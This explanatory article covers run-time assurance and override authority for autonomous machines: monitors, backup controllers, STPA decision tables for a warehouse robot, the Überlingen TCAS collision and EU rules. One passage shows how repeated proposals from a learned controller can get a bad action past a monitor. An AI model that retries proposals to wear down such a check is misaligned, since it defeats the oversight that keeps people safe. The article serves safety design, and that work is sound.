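# Separating routine safe operation from exceptional override authority in autonomous AI systems

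## Routine control, protection and override: the basic parts

An autonomous machine does its ordinary work without a person directing each step. In rare cases, someone or something must stop it, take over from it, or let it do what its safeguards forbid. Safety engineers assign routine control and these overrides to different equipment, and often to different people, so that a fault in routine control does not also disable the means of correcting it. Process plants used this arrangement long before learned models controlled vehicles, and they are still the easiest example to understand.

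Suppose a chemical plant heats a reactor. A control system reads the temperature and adjusts the heating valve all day to keep the product right. A separate shutdown system, with its own sensor and valve, can only cut off the heat when the temperature passes a fixed limit. Companies install process control mainly for economic reasons, according to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The shutdown system, or "trip", is there for safety. HSE advises that risk calculations should count a control system failure among the events that start an accident, and give the control system no credit for preventing one. A trip should also normally stay tripped until somebody resets it.

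### Three functions

The plant already has two of the three functions, routine control and protection. The routine controller does the ordinary work. In newer robots and cars it is often a learned model, software whose behaviour comes from training on data and which nobody can fully verify. Much of the technical literature uses the term "primary" or "high-performance" controller instead. Protection keeps the machine safe whatever the routine controller does. It needs a monitor, a separate part that checks the machine's state or its proposed action and can block, change or replace the action. Often it also needs a simpler, better verified backup controller, which takes over when the monitor intervenes.

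Exceptional authority is the right of a named person, body or system to issue an override or to decide a case outside the routine rules. The plant manager uses it to let a batch finish with one sensor disconnected. The trip also uses it, in a very narrow way, because its designers gave it the right to overrule the control system on one question.

An incident involving a fighter aircraft shows all three functions within ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000. The instructor, flying nearby, ordered a recovery three times by radio but could not move the student's controls. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet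 above the ground. The student was the routine controller and Auto GCAS provided the protection. A conscious pilot could have overridden it by interrupting the manoeuvre or switching the system off. Run-time assurance is the general name for using a monitor and a backup or filter to keep an unverified controller safe during operation.

The monitor has to act while action can still help, so "no collision yet" is too weak a test. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has hit nothing, but it can no longer avoid the wall. The safe set is the smaller group of states from which the machine can still avoid harm, given its brakes, motors and reaction time. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, works through the case of a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second:

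- it covers 0.30 m during its reaction time of 0.25 seconds
- it covers another 0.45 m while braking at 1.6 metres per second squared
- with a margin of 0.20 m, it needs 0.95 m of clear floor

If a pallet blocks the view and the robot has good evidence for only 0.80 m of clear space, the monitor should refuse the command, however confident the learned controller is. It doesn't have to stop the robot, because at 1.0 metre per second the same sum gives 0.76 m, which is within the 0.80 m.

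### Restrictive and permissive overrides

An override sets aside what the routine controller or a safeguard would otherwise do. A restrictive override makes the machine slow down, stop or do less, as with the trip and the slowed robot. A permissive override lets the machine do something its controller or safeguards would otherwise prevent. One common form is the bypass, which deliberately and temporarily suspends a safeguard, for instance while a technician replaces a sensor.

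Mistakes in the two directions have different consequences. A mistaken stop usually interrupts service, and people notice it at once, but the loss can still be large. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) calls the downtime of a large industrial operation "often prohibitively expensive". It describes a factory where one change to the control code had halted the whole process, and the line manager wanted nothing more to do with improvements.

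Mistakenly releasing a safeguard may cause no harm for weeks, because the machine runs normally until the hazard arrives. Suppose a plant's temperature runs away once in ten years, and its trip has a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 100, meaning that it fails to act one time in a hundred when needed. The plant would then have one accident in a thousand years. If the trip is left bypassed, the rate rises to one in ten years, even though the plant looks the same on an ordinary day.

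Regulators seem to have made it easy to refuse an unsafe demand and hard to release a system from its normal limits. The eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, a rule for commercial nuclear plants in the online edition of US federal regulations, allows a reactor to vary its output with grid demand so long as an automatic protection system, an automated control system or a licensed operator can immediately refuse a demand that threatens safe operation. The plant may depart from a licence condition only in an emergency, when the action is immediately necessary to protect the public and no adequate action within the rules is apparent. A senior operator or a generally licensed reactor operator must approve the step beforehand.

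Stopping is not always harmless. HSE distinguishes passive protection, such as cutting the power, from protection that has to keep doing something, such as emergency cooling or injecting a chemical that slows a reaction. In a reaction that produces its own heat, switching off the stirrer or the cooling can cause a runaway. An aeroplane cannot halt in mid-air, so a backup controller may fly it in a safe circle instead. For vehicles, the usual term is minimal risk condition, meaning the stable, usually stopped, condition to which the controller or its backup brings a vehicle that should not continue. A car that stops on a railway crossing has not reached this condition.

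### Who can hold exceptional authority

Five kinds of holder appear in present rules and designs.

- A person on the spot. Under the eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the pilot is the final authority on the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action the pilot may depart from any rule in that part of the regulations, as far as the emergency requires, and must explain the departure in writing if the regulator asks.
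- A remote person. The eCFR's *In-flight emergency* gives the same freedom to the remote pilot of a small drone. With driverless cars the remote person's role varies. Remote assistance is advice to a vehicle that keeps doing its own driving, while in remote driving the distant person operates the vehicle.
- An outside official. In April 2026 California's motor vehicle department announced rules that let local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars. The manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving the message, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The official never touches a car. The emergency-response provisions have applied since 1 July 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*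 records.
- An automatic system. Pilots must ordinarily keep to the clearance that air traffic control has given them, but the eCFR's *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions* excuses a departure in response to an advisory from the on-board collision-avoidance system. On that one question a device in the cockpit outranks an official on the ground, although the pilot still does the flying.
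- A second AI system. This is the least settled case. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue against it for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's AI systems. They would use such models as assistants, with independent checks on their output wherever engineers can state formally what counts as correct. The design in *GURU* (2026), a system of learned agents for engineering and operations, follows a similar line: a rules engine, not another learned model, decides between the agents and a validated algorithm.

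### From shutdown systems to learned controllers

The plant trip compares a few measurements with fixed limits, which is enough when the danger is an unsafe temperature. The UK Health and Safety Executive has had guidance on using programmable electronics for such safety work since 1987. Improving control software while it was running something dangerous was a different problem.

The usual defence against failure was to run the same program on several computers and take a majority vote. Sha and colleagues noticed that this made improvement nearly impossible. Upgrading one computer in three has no effect because the other two outvote it. If two are upgraded, they outvote the third even when the new version has a bug. Sha and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture, in which a new, complex controller runs the equipment while simpler, trusted software stands ready to take over. They demonstrated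 it on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it. Audience members were invited to rewrite the control program as it ran, bugs included, and their changes could improve the pole's control but not make it worse.

Simplex was originally designed for safe upgrades and was applied to learned models later. Crenshaw (2008) credits Lui Sha's 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, with describing the switch between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one, and argues that the idea applies well beyond that design. *GURU* recounts how aerospace engineers applied it to flight control and spacecraft, and the *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists several versions for cars. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich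 and colleagues (2026) used Simplex on a mobile robot whose controller had learned by imitating examples. The robot stayed safe even when they injected faults. Standards bodies now address this approach to some extent. The scope of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, includes using non-AI safety functions to guard equipment that an AI system controls.

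Learned controllers make the separation more attractive because the proofs engineers use for classical controllers do not work on them. A classical control law is a short set of equations, and an engineer can often prove that the machine will settle where it should. Jäger and colleagues note that the trade-off is cautious performance. A learned controller performs better but lacks that proof. Researchers have verified some neural-network controllers, but Hobbs and colleagues find that the complexity of these systems often rules out rigorous guarantees, and in October 2026 Zheng and colleagues still described complete verification of realistic learned systems as out of reach.

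Testing cannot establish the reliability that aviation expects. Commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" if it occurs about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence by flying alone would take roughly three billion hours without a failure, or more than three centuries for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. Strictly speaking, the testing would have to start over after any retraining.

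With a separate monitor and backup, the safety argument rests mainly on parts small enough to verify. Checking them gets no harder as the routine controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the work when they change that controller. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) attach the safety case to the gate, so the learned part behind it can change freely. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller supplies the skill, but it keeps control of the machine only while the monitor's conditions hold. Hobbs and colleagues caution that run-time assurance should add to some existing confidence in the routine controller rather than replace it.

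### Each power to overrule adds a way to fail

Auto GCAS can save an unconscious pilot, but with a failed navigation unit it could roll a healthy aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore added integrity checks and barred it from acting when a supporting subsystem has failed, so a pilot who passes out during such a failure has no protection. The off switch involves a similar trade-off. It lets pilots stop a faulty system, but one pilot predicted that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave the next real dive uncorrected.

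People with authority handle cases that no designer foresaw, but they also miss things. HSE assumes that an operator typically fails to take the correct action one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. A remote link lets a specialist diagnose problems at a plant, but it also allows a fault or mistaken command to start unexpected operations or alter the safety software.

Two parts can also be less separate than they look. In Or's warehouse, the learned planner proposes a shortcut based on an out-of-date map, and the low-level controller that should catch the error accepts it because it relies on the same map. No alarm sounds because neither part detects the error. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or wrong assumption defeats two supposedly separate parts at once.

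Wan and colleagues found a subtler flaw in the gate itself. Many planners try again after each refusal, which gives the monitor more chances to make a mistake. If a monitor wrongly admits a bad action 5% of the time, every proposal is bad, and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that a bad action gets through is 1 − 0.95^k after k tries. That is 40% after ten tries and 92% after fifty, even if the controller isn't malicious. If the errors always occur together, the chance stays at 5%. The risk therefore depends on how far the errors coincide, which tests of single proposals don't measure. Wan and colleagues propose that the monitor work out the whole set of acceptable actions before it sees any proposal, and that the error limit apply to that set. Retrying then doesn't improve the controller's chances of getting a bad action through.

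## Deciding who may decide what

A monitor, a backup controller and a stop button can work against each other if nobody has decided which one prevails and when. Designers can settle this in a table with one row for each decision that the machine or the people responsible for it may have to make. Each row lists who proposes the action, who must approve it, who can veto it, how much time is available, whether anyone can undo the action, and what happens if nobody answers. The last entry is easy to leave out, but it may matter most in a fire, when the supervisor has left the building and can't respond.

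### Finding the decisions

Designers who fill in the rows from memory will cover only the situations they happen to think of. A hazard analysis gives a more systematic list. One suitable method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) sets out in four steps. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, not just of components, so the same analysis covers software, operators and managers.

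Analysts first list the losses that the people affected consider unacceptable. For a warehouse robot, these might be an injury, damaged goods and a delayed evacuation. They then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to such a loss in worst-case surroundings. For example, the robot is too close to a person to stop in time, obstructs an escape route, or carries an unstable load. "Brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard, so it is not listed as one. The handbook recommends seven to ten hazards at most. Analysts then invert each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the robot must not obstruct an escape route".

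Next the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram in which commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. In the warehouse, a site safety manager sets the rules, a shift supervisor assigns jobs, the routine controller picks a route and speed, the monitor can cut the speed, and anyone on the floor can press a stop button. The analysts give each of these a responsibility, work out what information it requires, and then identify the feedback that would provide it. The handbook's example is an airliner's brakes. The brake computer has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs wheel speeds to detect one. The crew have to switch off a faulty brake computer, so they need a signal that it is faulty. Sometimes the diagram alone reveals a flaw, such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same part with no way to resolve the conflict.

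In the third step the analysts take each command and look for the circumstances in which it would be unsafe. There are four ways this can happen, which the handbook describes as a provably complete set. Applied to the monitor's "stop" command, they give:

- The monitor does not send it, although a person is within the robot's stopping distance.
- The monitor sends it while the robot is standing in an escape route during a fire.
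- The monitor sends it too late for the brakes to help.
- The monitor releases it too soon, before the person has moved away.

In the second case, the stop creates the hazard. STPA keeps an unsafe command on the list even when another safeguard should catch it, because that safeguard may fail.

The last step is to work out why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might never take effect. For example, a supervisor might release the robot into an aisle based on a camera image that is twenty seconds old, or press "stop" just as the radio link drops. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) keeps the same four steps but gives these scenarios a more formal structure, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

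STPA supplies the rows of the decision table, since each unsafe command marks a decision that needs an owner. It also identifies the information that the owner must have. The designer still has to add the approvals, vetoes, deadlines and defaults.

Some decisions remain unassigned until someone looks for them. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that is told to grasp a cup but closes its gripper on empty air. The movement controller records a completed trajectory, the predictive model finds no mismatch, and the planner logs no errors. No part of the design is responsible for checking that the cup is in the hand. The paper's robot software assigns that check to a separate verifier, which returns success, failure or "replan". A decision table should have separate rows for "is the task finished?" and "is it safe to resume?"

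### Choosing an owner

The owner of a decision must notice the problem, decide and act while the machine still has time to respond, which rules out many candidates. Suppose a person steps out 1.5 m in front of the warehouse robot, which needs 0.95 m of clear floor to stop from 1.2 metres per second. The robot covers the remaining 0.55 m in 0.46 seconds. A remote supervisor who needs ten seconds to look at a video feed and press a button would act after the robot had travelled 12 m, so only an automatic monitor can own this decision.

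But the fastest candidate may not have the necessary information. The robot's scanner measures distances better than any supervisor, but it cannot show which exit the fire warden is sending people to. Small gaps in feedback matter too. The *STPA Handbook* describes an aircraft simulator whose software left out the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops. Without that cue, pilots braked harder and longer than necessary, and the simulator's pedals broke, which did not happen in the real aircraft.

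Whether a person can review each case depends on how often cases arise. Suppose one supervisor oversees 40 robots during an eight-hour shift. If each robot meets three blocked aisles, the supervisor has 120 cases, which take half the shift at two minutes each. If each robot passes close to a person 200 times, there are 8,000 cases, or one every 3.6 seconds. Nobody can review that many individually, so a person should set the rule and leave the individual cases to the monitor.

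Finally, an action that is easy to undo needs less approval beforehand. A detour takes a minute, and the robot can turn back. But before a machine restarts under a raised load, where a technician may be standing, someone should go and look. For the same reason, if nobody answers, the machine should normally do whatever leaves the most options open.

These criteria often point to different owners, and the usual solution is to split the decision. The monitor stops the robot at once, and a person with better information decides later whether it may go on. Once the robot has stopped, that person can take ten minutes to make a decision that could not have waited a second while it was moving. This works only where waiting does no harm. Otherwise, the person with the information has to decide in advance by writing down what the machine may do and under which conditions.

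The number of owners also matters. The handbook compares controllers that act in parallel with a chain of command. Several operators who can each abort an operation will act faster than a chain, but each may assume that another is dealing with the problem. A chain makes responsibility clearer, but it reacts more slowly and depends more on whoever is in the middle. For most machines, it seems right to combine the two by letting many people stop the machine and few release it. Two people who both press "stop" do not contradict each other, as they would if they gave different directions.

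### A table for a warehouse robot

The figures below are invented for illustration, and a real site would replace them with its own measurements.

| Decision | Proposes | Must approve | Can veto | Time to decide | Can anyone undo it? | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or stop for a person close by | Monitor | Nobody | Nobody | Under 0.5 s | Yes, the robot can resume | The monitor acts alone, and the robot waits for clear floor |
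| Go round a blocked aisle on permitted routes | Routine controller | Monitor | Shift supervisor; anyone at a stop button | Minutes | Yes | The robot takes the detour if the monitor's checks pass |
| Go round a blocked aisle through a pedestrian zone | Routine controller | Floor supervisor, after looking at the zone | Monitor; anyone at a stop button | 10 minutes | Partly: the robot can back out, but an injury is permanent | The robot waits, then returns to its bay |
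| Leave an escape route by a forbidden walkway during a fire alarm | Routine controller | Site safety manager, in advance | Monitor; fire warden; anyone at a stop button | 10 s | Not for anyone the robot delays or hits | The robot goes if every written condition holds; otherwise it pulls in against the racking and stops |
| Stop relying on a faulty scanner | Monitor | Nobody | Nobody | Under 0.5 s | Yes, after a repair | The backup controller stops the robot, which stays put until a technician clears it |
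| Restart after someone has pressed "stop" | Shift supervisor | The person who pressed it, or the floor supervisor on the spot | Monitor; anyone at a stop button | No limit | No, if someone is under the load | The robot stays stopped |

The blocked aisle takes up two rows because the same obstacle can lead to two different decisions. On permitted routes, a mistake wastes a few minutes, so the routine controller and monitor can handle it. A pedestrian zone is off limits because people there do not expect a robot. Letting a robot in is a permissive override, and someone who can see who is in the zone decides whether to approve it.

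The fire row is harder. Suppose the alarm sounds while the robot is carrying a loaded pallet in an aisle that people will use to get out. A fire door has closed across the robot's permitted route, and the only other way out of the aisle is along 6 metres of pedestrian walkway, which robots may not enter. Stopping would block the escape route. Crossing the walkway at 0.3 metres per second takes 20 seconds, so if the first people arrive 30 seconds after the alarm, there are 10 seconds to make the decision. By then the shift supervisor may be heading for the exit.

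The site safety manager therefore decides in advance and writes the permission down. It might cover that one walkway, at that speed, only while the alarm panel is sending its signal and the scanner shows the walkway empty. The monitor then checks these four simple conditions and doesn't have to assess the fire. A warden who sees people coming can still press "stop".

It might be better to remove the row altogether. STPA identifies unsafe situations so that designers can first try to eliminate them. If a site never lets robots wait in an escape route, a robot will seldom need to use a forbidden walkway to leave one.

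### Five outcomes of a run-time check

The table is a plan made in an office. While the robot is working, software has to turn it into an answer for each proposed action, often several times a second. Or describes five possible answers:

- *Authorize*: the action goes ahead unchanged, like the ordinary detour.
- *Modify*: the monitor substitutes an acceptable action close to the proposed one, such as the same path at a lower speed.
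- *Block*: the monitor refuses the action, for example a route into the pedestrian zone that nobody has approved.
- *Fall back*: a safe stop or the backup controller replaces the routine controller's plan, as when the scanner fails.
- *Escalate*: the monitor refers the decision to a person, such as the floor supervisor.

In Or's scheme, an action receives an "authorize" decision only if it passes every required check, and the learned model's confidence is not one of them. The request must make sense and comply with policy, the estimate of the surroundings must be reliable, and the action must be physically possible, safe over the next few moments and permitted at that location. There must also be a fallback and a record of the decision.

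Or's conservative version of the test counts uncertainty against an action by requiring the action to be safe in the worst state of the world consistent with the evidence. If the scanner reports 1.05 m of clear floor but may be wrong by 0.15 m, the monitor must use 0.90 m. The robot needs more than that at full speed, so the monitor's decision changes from "authorize" to "modify". As the evidence gets older, the range of possible states widens and fewer actions pass.

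The five answers overlap somewhat. "Block" only settles what the machine will not do, so a robot that is already moving also needs a fallback. "Escalate" needs one too, because the robot must do something while it waits for the person, and it is worth offering only where the table allows enough time for a reply. The categories are easy to confuse, even in Or's own scoring formula, which counts "modify", "block" and "escalate" as interventions but leaves out "fall back". A monitor that correctly handed a dangerous situation to the backup would therefore get no credit for it.

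Or is the founder and chief executive of STATE16, a company in this business, and so has a commercial interest in the case for a separate authorization layer. The paper is a literature review, and the five answers it proposes are useful as a vocabulary but are not a tested product. The paper leaves open when a system should block, modify or escalate, so each site has to settle that in its own decision table.

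### Two orders at once: the Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that is separate from air traffic control. When two equipped aircraft come too close, their TCAS computers issue coordinated instructions, called resolution advisories, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructs what happened next in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

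The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend only 43 seconds before the collision. Its crew began descending. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain followed the advisory, but the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

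*Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's study of the accident, reports that the Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. Each crew was following its own airline's training. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one, while the Boeing's operator had trained its crews to follow TCAS even when the controller's instructions conflicted with it. Each policy was clear enough on its own, but TCAS can coordinate two aircraft only if both crews obey it.

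Much else had gone wrong in Zurich. The controller was alone, working two screens about ten feet apart, and maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines. A colleague in Karlsruhe saw the danger on radar but couldn't get through by phone. The Boeing's crew reported a TCAS descent 23 seconds after their TCAS began sounding, but the controller did not notice the message. The BFU listed the staffing failures among the causes, along with the incomplete and partly contradictory international rules on TCAS.

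A near-collision in Japan in January 2001 had already given warning of this danger. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed despite a TCAS advisory to climb, while the other aircraft, a DC-10, was descending on its own advisory. The crews could see each other and avoided a collision with last-moment manoeuvres, which seriously injured nine people on the 747.

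On the four criteria, TCAS is better placed than the controller to make this decision. Its advisory comes about 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, and its designers expected the crew to be climbing or descending at the required rate within five seconds. That leaves no time to consult the controller. TCAS also has the other aircraft's advisory, which the controller lacks. Such encounters are rare, and a collision is irreversible.

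In October 2002 the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow the advisory regardless of the controller's orders. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopted stronger rules on 13 March 2003, which took effect on 27 November that year, according to the FAA. Under ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services — Aircraft Operations*, pilots must follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground take precedence over TCAS.

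The European version, which the UK also keeps, specifies when the controller gives up responsibility and when the controller takes it back. Under UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, a controller who hears of an advisory must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller stops being responsible for keeping the affected aircraft apart when the aircraft departs from its clearance to follow the advisory, or when the pilot reports one. The controller becomes responsible again after acknowledging that the aircraft has resumed its clearance, or when the crew accept a new one.

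ICAO notes that controllers can still contradict an advisory in good faith, because they don't know about it unless the pilot tells them. For this reason, the BFU recommended an automatic data link to the ground. Crews also don't always follow advisories. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has warned that some crews read their manuals as permission to disregard an advisory when they think they can see the other aircraft. Engineers allowed for this in 2008 by revising the TCAS software to reverse an advisory more readily when both aircraft are climbing or both are descending.

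The accident suggests that the warehouse needs another rule alongside the table, to decide which order takes priority when two valid orders conflict. If the shift supervisor's screen sends "go" while a worker holds down a stop button, "stop" should take priority until someone on the spot releases it. Every manual, training course and piece of software on the site should use the same priorities, and the person whose order is overridden should find out at once.

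### What European law fixes in advance

EU legislators have already made some of these choices. The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), as adopted in 2023, covers machines whose behaviour or logic changes as they operate, which it calls self-evolving. Broadly, the control system must keep such a machine within its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct it at any time. For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation provides for a remote supervisor who can only stop the machine, start it, or send it to a safe position. Approving a trip through a pedestrian zone goes beyond those powers, which is another reason to give that decision to someone on the floor.

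The regulation was originally due to apply from January 2027, but EU legislators have since amended it. A designer should check the consolidated text for the current date and requirements.

Article 14 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. This obligation does not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation of July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Leaseurope, the European leasing federation, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. FEDIL, a Luxembourg industry federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties.

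Published summaries differ on whether Article 14 will apply directly to a warehouse robot. FEDIL and the National Law Review list machinery among the embedded products with the 2028 date. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that under the new law the AI Act will not apply directly to products covered by the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission can then add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI through secondary legislation under that regulation. SCL's account is more specific, and it fits the law's full title, quoted in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), which lists the Machinery Regulation among the laws amended. A robot maker should probably plan on the Machinery Regulation as the main source of its duties and watch for the Commission's additions. The operator of a stand-alone AI system that helps to run critical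 infrastructure should plan for Article 14 to apply from December 2027.

Under either law, the designer still has to fill in the time column. Giving a trained supervisor a stop function helps meet Article 14, but it does not protect a person 1.5 m in front of the robot, who needs a decision within half a second.

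## Building the routine channel: controller, monitor and backup

A supervisor cannot answer within half a second, so the robot needs its own way to catch a dangerous command. Run-time assurance does this with a loop that starts again for every command. In the warehouse robot, one pass through the loop might take a tenth of a second:

1. The routine controller reads the sensors and proposes a command, such as "drive at 1.2 metres per second".
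2. The monitor predicts where the robot would be, and how fast it would be moving, after following that command for one pass. It then works out whether the backup controller could still keep the robot safe from there.
3. If the backup could, the proposed command goes to the motors. If not, the backup's command goes to the motors instead.

The monitor has to test the predicted state, a check that Hobbs and colleagues describe as a probe step. If the robot can only just stop in time, a monitor that tested only the present state would allow a command to accelerate, and a tenth of a second later the backup could no longer stop the robot in time. Testing the predicted state lets the monitor block the command while the backup can still stop it in time.

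The monitor needs only the present state, the proposed command and a model of how the robot moves. It doesn't check whether the command is a good way to reach the pallet.

### Allowed states and safe states

For a car or robot heading straight at an obstacle, the state is the clear distance d and the speed v. The allowed states are those in which the machine has not yet broken a rule. If the rule is "do not hit the obstacle", every state with d > 0 is allowed, whatever the speed.

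The safe set is smaller. A machine that starts inside it can stay inside it for ever, given the right controls. The car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour is in an allowed state but outside the safe set. Even if it brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 125 metres to stop. Leaving reaction time aside, a car that can brake at a rate a travels v²/2a while stopping. It is in the safe set if that distance is no greater than d, which engineers usually rearrange as:

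h = 2ad − v² ≥ 0

The number h measures how much room the car has left. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. Because the speed is squared, a car four times as far from the wall can safely go only twice as fast.

The size of the safe set depends on the backup as well as the machine. A robot whose backup can only brake has fewer safe states than one whose backup can also steer around an obstacle. Designers want the set to be as large as possible, because the routine controller can work freely only inside it.

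For the car, one line of algebra gives the whole set. More complicated machines need other methods. Engineers can compute a safe region in advance and store it, so the monitor only has to check whether the predicted state lies inside. This check takes little computation while the machine is running, but Hobbs and colleagues note that the methods for computing the region work poorly for complex machines and often find a region much smaller than the true one.

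The alternative is to simulate the backup at every pass. The monitor checks that the backup would break no rules while bringing the machine to a condition engineers already know is safe, such as standing still for a robot or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. Simulation adapts more easily to changing surroundings, but it takes more computing power, and small errors in the model can grow as the simulation runs further ahead.

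### Switching and filtering

Or's stopping-distance formula for the warehouse robot adds a reaction delay τ and a margin m:

stopping distance = vτ + v²/2a + m

With the robot's figures (τ = 0.25 s, a = 1.6 m/s², m = 0.20 m), it needs 0.95 m of clear floor at 1.2 metres per second, as already worked out. Suppose the robot is moving slowly, the routine controller requests 1.2 metres per second, and the scanner can confirm only 0.80 m of clear floor. A switching monitor, as in the Simplex architecture, rejects the command and lets the backup stop the robot.

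A filter looks for the acceptable command closest to the one proposed. Setting the stopping distance to 0.80 m and solving for v gives about 1.04 metres per second. The filter therefore cuts the requested speed by 13%, and the robot keeps moving. The limit falls as the robot gets closer to the obstacle:

| Reliable clear floor | Highest acceptable speed |
|---|---|
| 0.95 m | 1.20 m/s |
| 0.80 m | 1.04 m/s |
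| 0.60 m | 0.80 m/s |
| 0.40 m | 0.49 m/s |
| 0.20 m | 0 |

If the pallet stays where it is, the filter slows the robot to a halt 20 cm from it. If the view clears, the robot can speed up again without having stopped.

The filter has no such advantage if the robot is travelling at 1.2 m/s when the clear floor ahead shrinks to 0.80 m. Reaction and braking take 0.75 m, so the robot can stop 5 cm short of the pallet only if it brakes as hard as it can all the way. A filter and a switch would therefore do the same thing.

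A speed table is enough for this robot. For machines in general, the usual basis for a filter is the control barrier condition:

ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here x is the state, u is the command, h is the measure of remaining room, and ḣ is the rate at which h would change under u. The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The machine may use up its remaining room, but only more and more slowly as it nears the boundary, and not at all once it is there. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the routine controller's proposal.

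The warehouse robot shows how this works. Leaving out the reaction delay to keep the algebra short, h = 3.2(d − 0.2) − v². The distance shrinks at the rate v, so if u is the robot's acceleration, ḣ = −2v(1.6 + u). If α simply multiplies h by a constant k, the condition becomes:

u ≤ kh/2v − 1.6

On the boundary h is zero, so the robot must brake at the full 1.6 m/s². When the robot is 0.80 m from the pallet and moving at 1.0 m/s, h is 0.92. It must then brake at 1.14 m/s² if k = 1, but may accelerate at up to 0.24 m/s² if k = 4. The filter therefore steps in earlier and more gently when k is small.

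The function h has to include the speed, unless the designer uses a more elaborate barrier. Acceleration changes the speed first and the distance only afterwards, so if h were just "stay 20 cm from the pallet", the command u would not appear in ḣ and the filter would have nothing to adjust.

The best moment to intervene also depends on what people will accept. In a 1995 study for Auto GCAS, the system that saved the F-16 student, designers asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and start a recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided not to count an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to pull up, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

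### Choosing between them

Hobbs and colleagues simulated the switch and the filter on a simple vehicle that starts at rest near a wall and whose routine controller always commands full acceleration. Both kept the vehicle within about the same range of positions and speeds. The switch jumped from full acceleration to full braking. The filter changed the command gradually but held the vehicle back slightly more.

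Filtering looks better on this evidence, but the vehicle was very simple. Jäger and colleagues chose switching for their delivery robot for several reasons. A filter must solve an optimisation problem at every pass, and for many machines nobody can guarantee that the computer will finish in time. The problem may also have no solution, for example when two safety rules conflict or the motors are too weak to satisfy the condition. Finding a valid h for a complicated machine is also an unsolved problem. Hobbs and colleagues agree that a filter should have a backup controller for passes in which it finds no acceptable command.

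Hobbs and colleagues say that filters produce smooth output, but Jäger and colleagues warn that small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the safety condition on and off many times a second. Both may be right, since filters are smooth mathematically but real sensors and motors introduce fluctuations.

Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands and give the backup more weight as danger approaches. This avoids a sudden handover, but the commands can cancel each other. If one controller steers left of a pillar and the other steers right, the averaged command leads straight into it. Jäger and colleagues consider such designs hard to certify.

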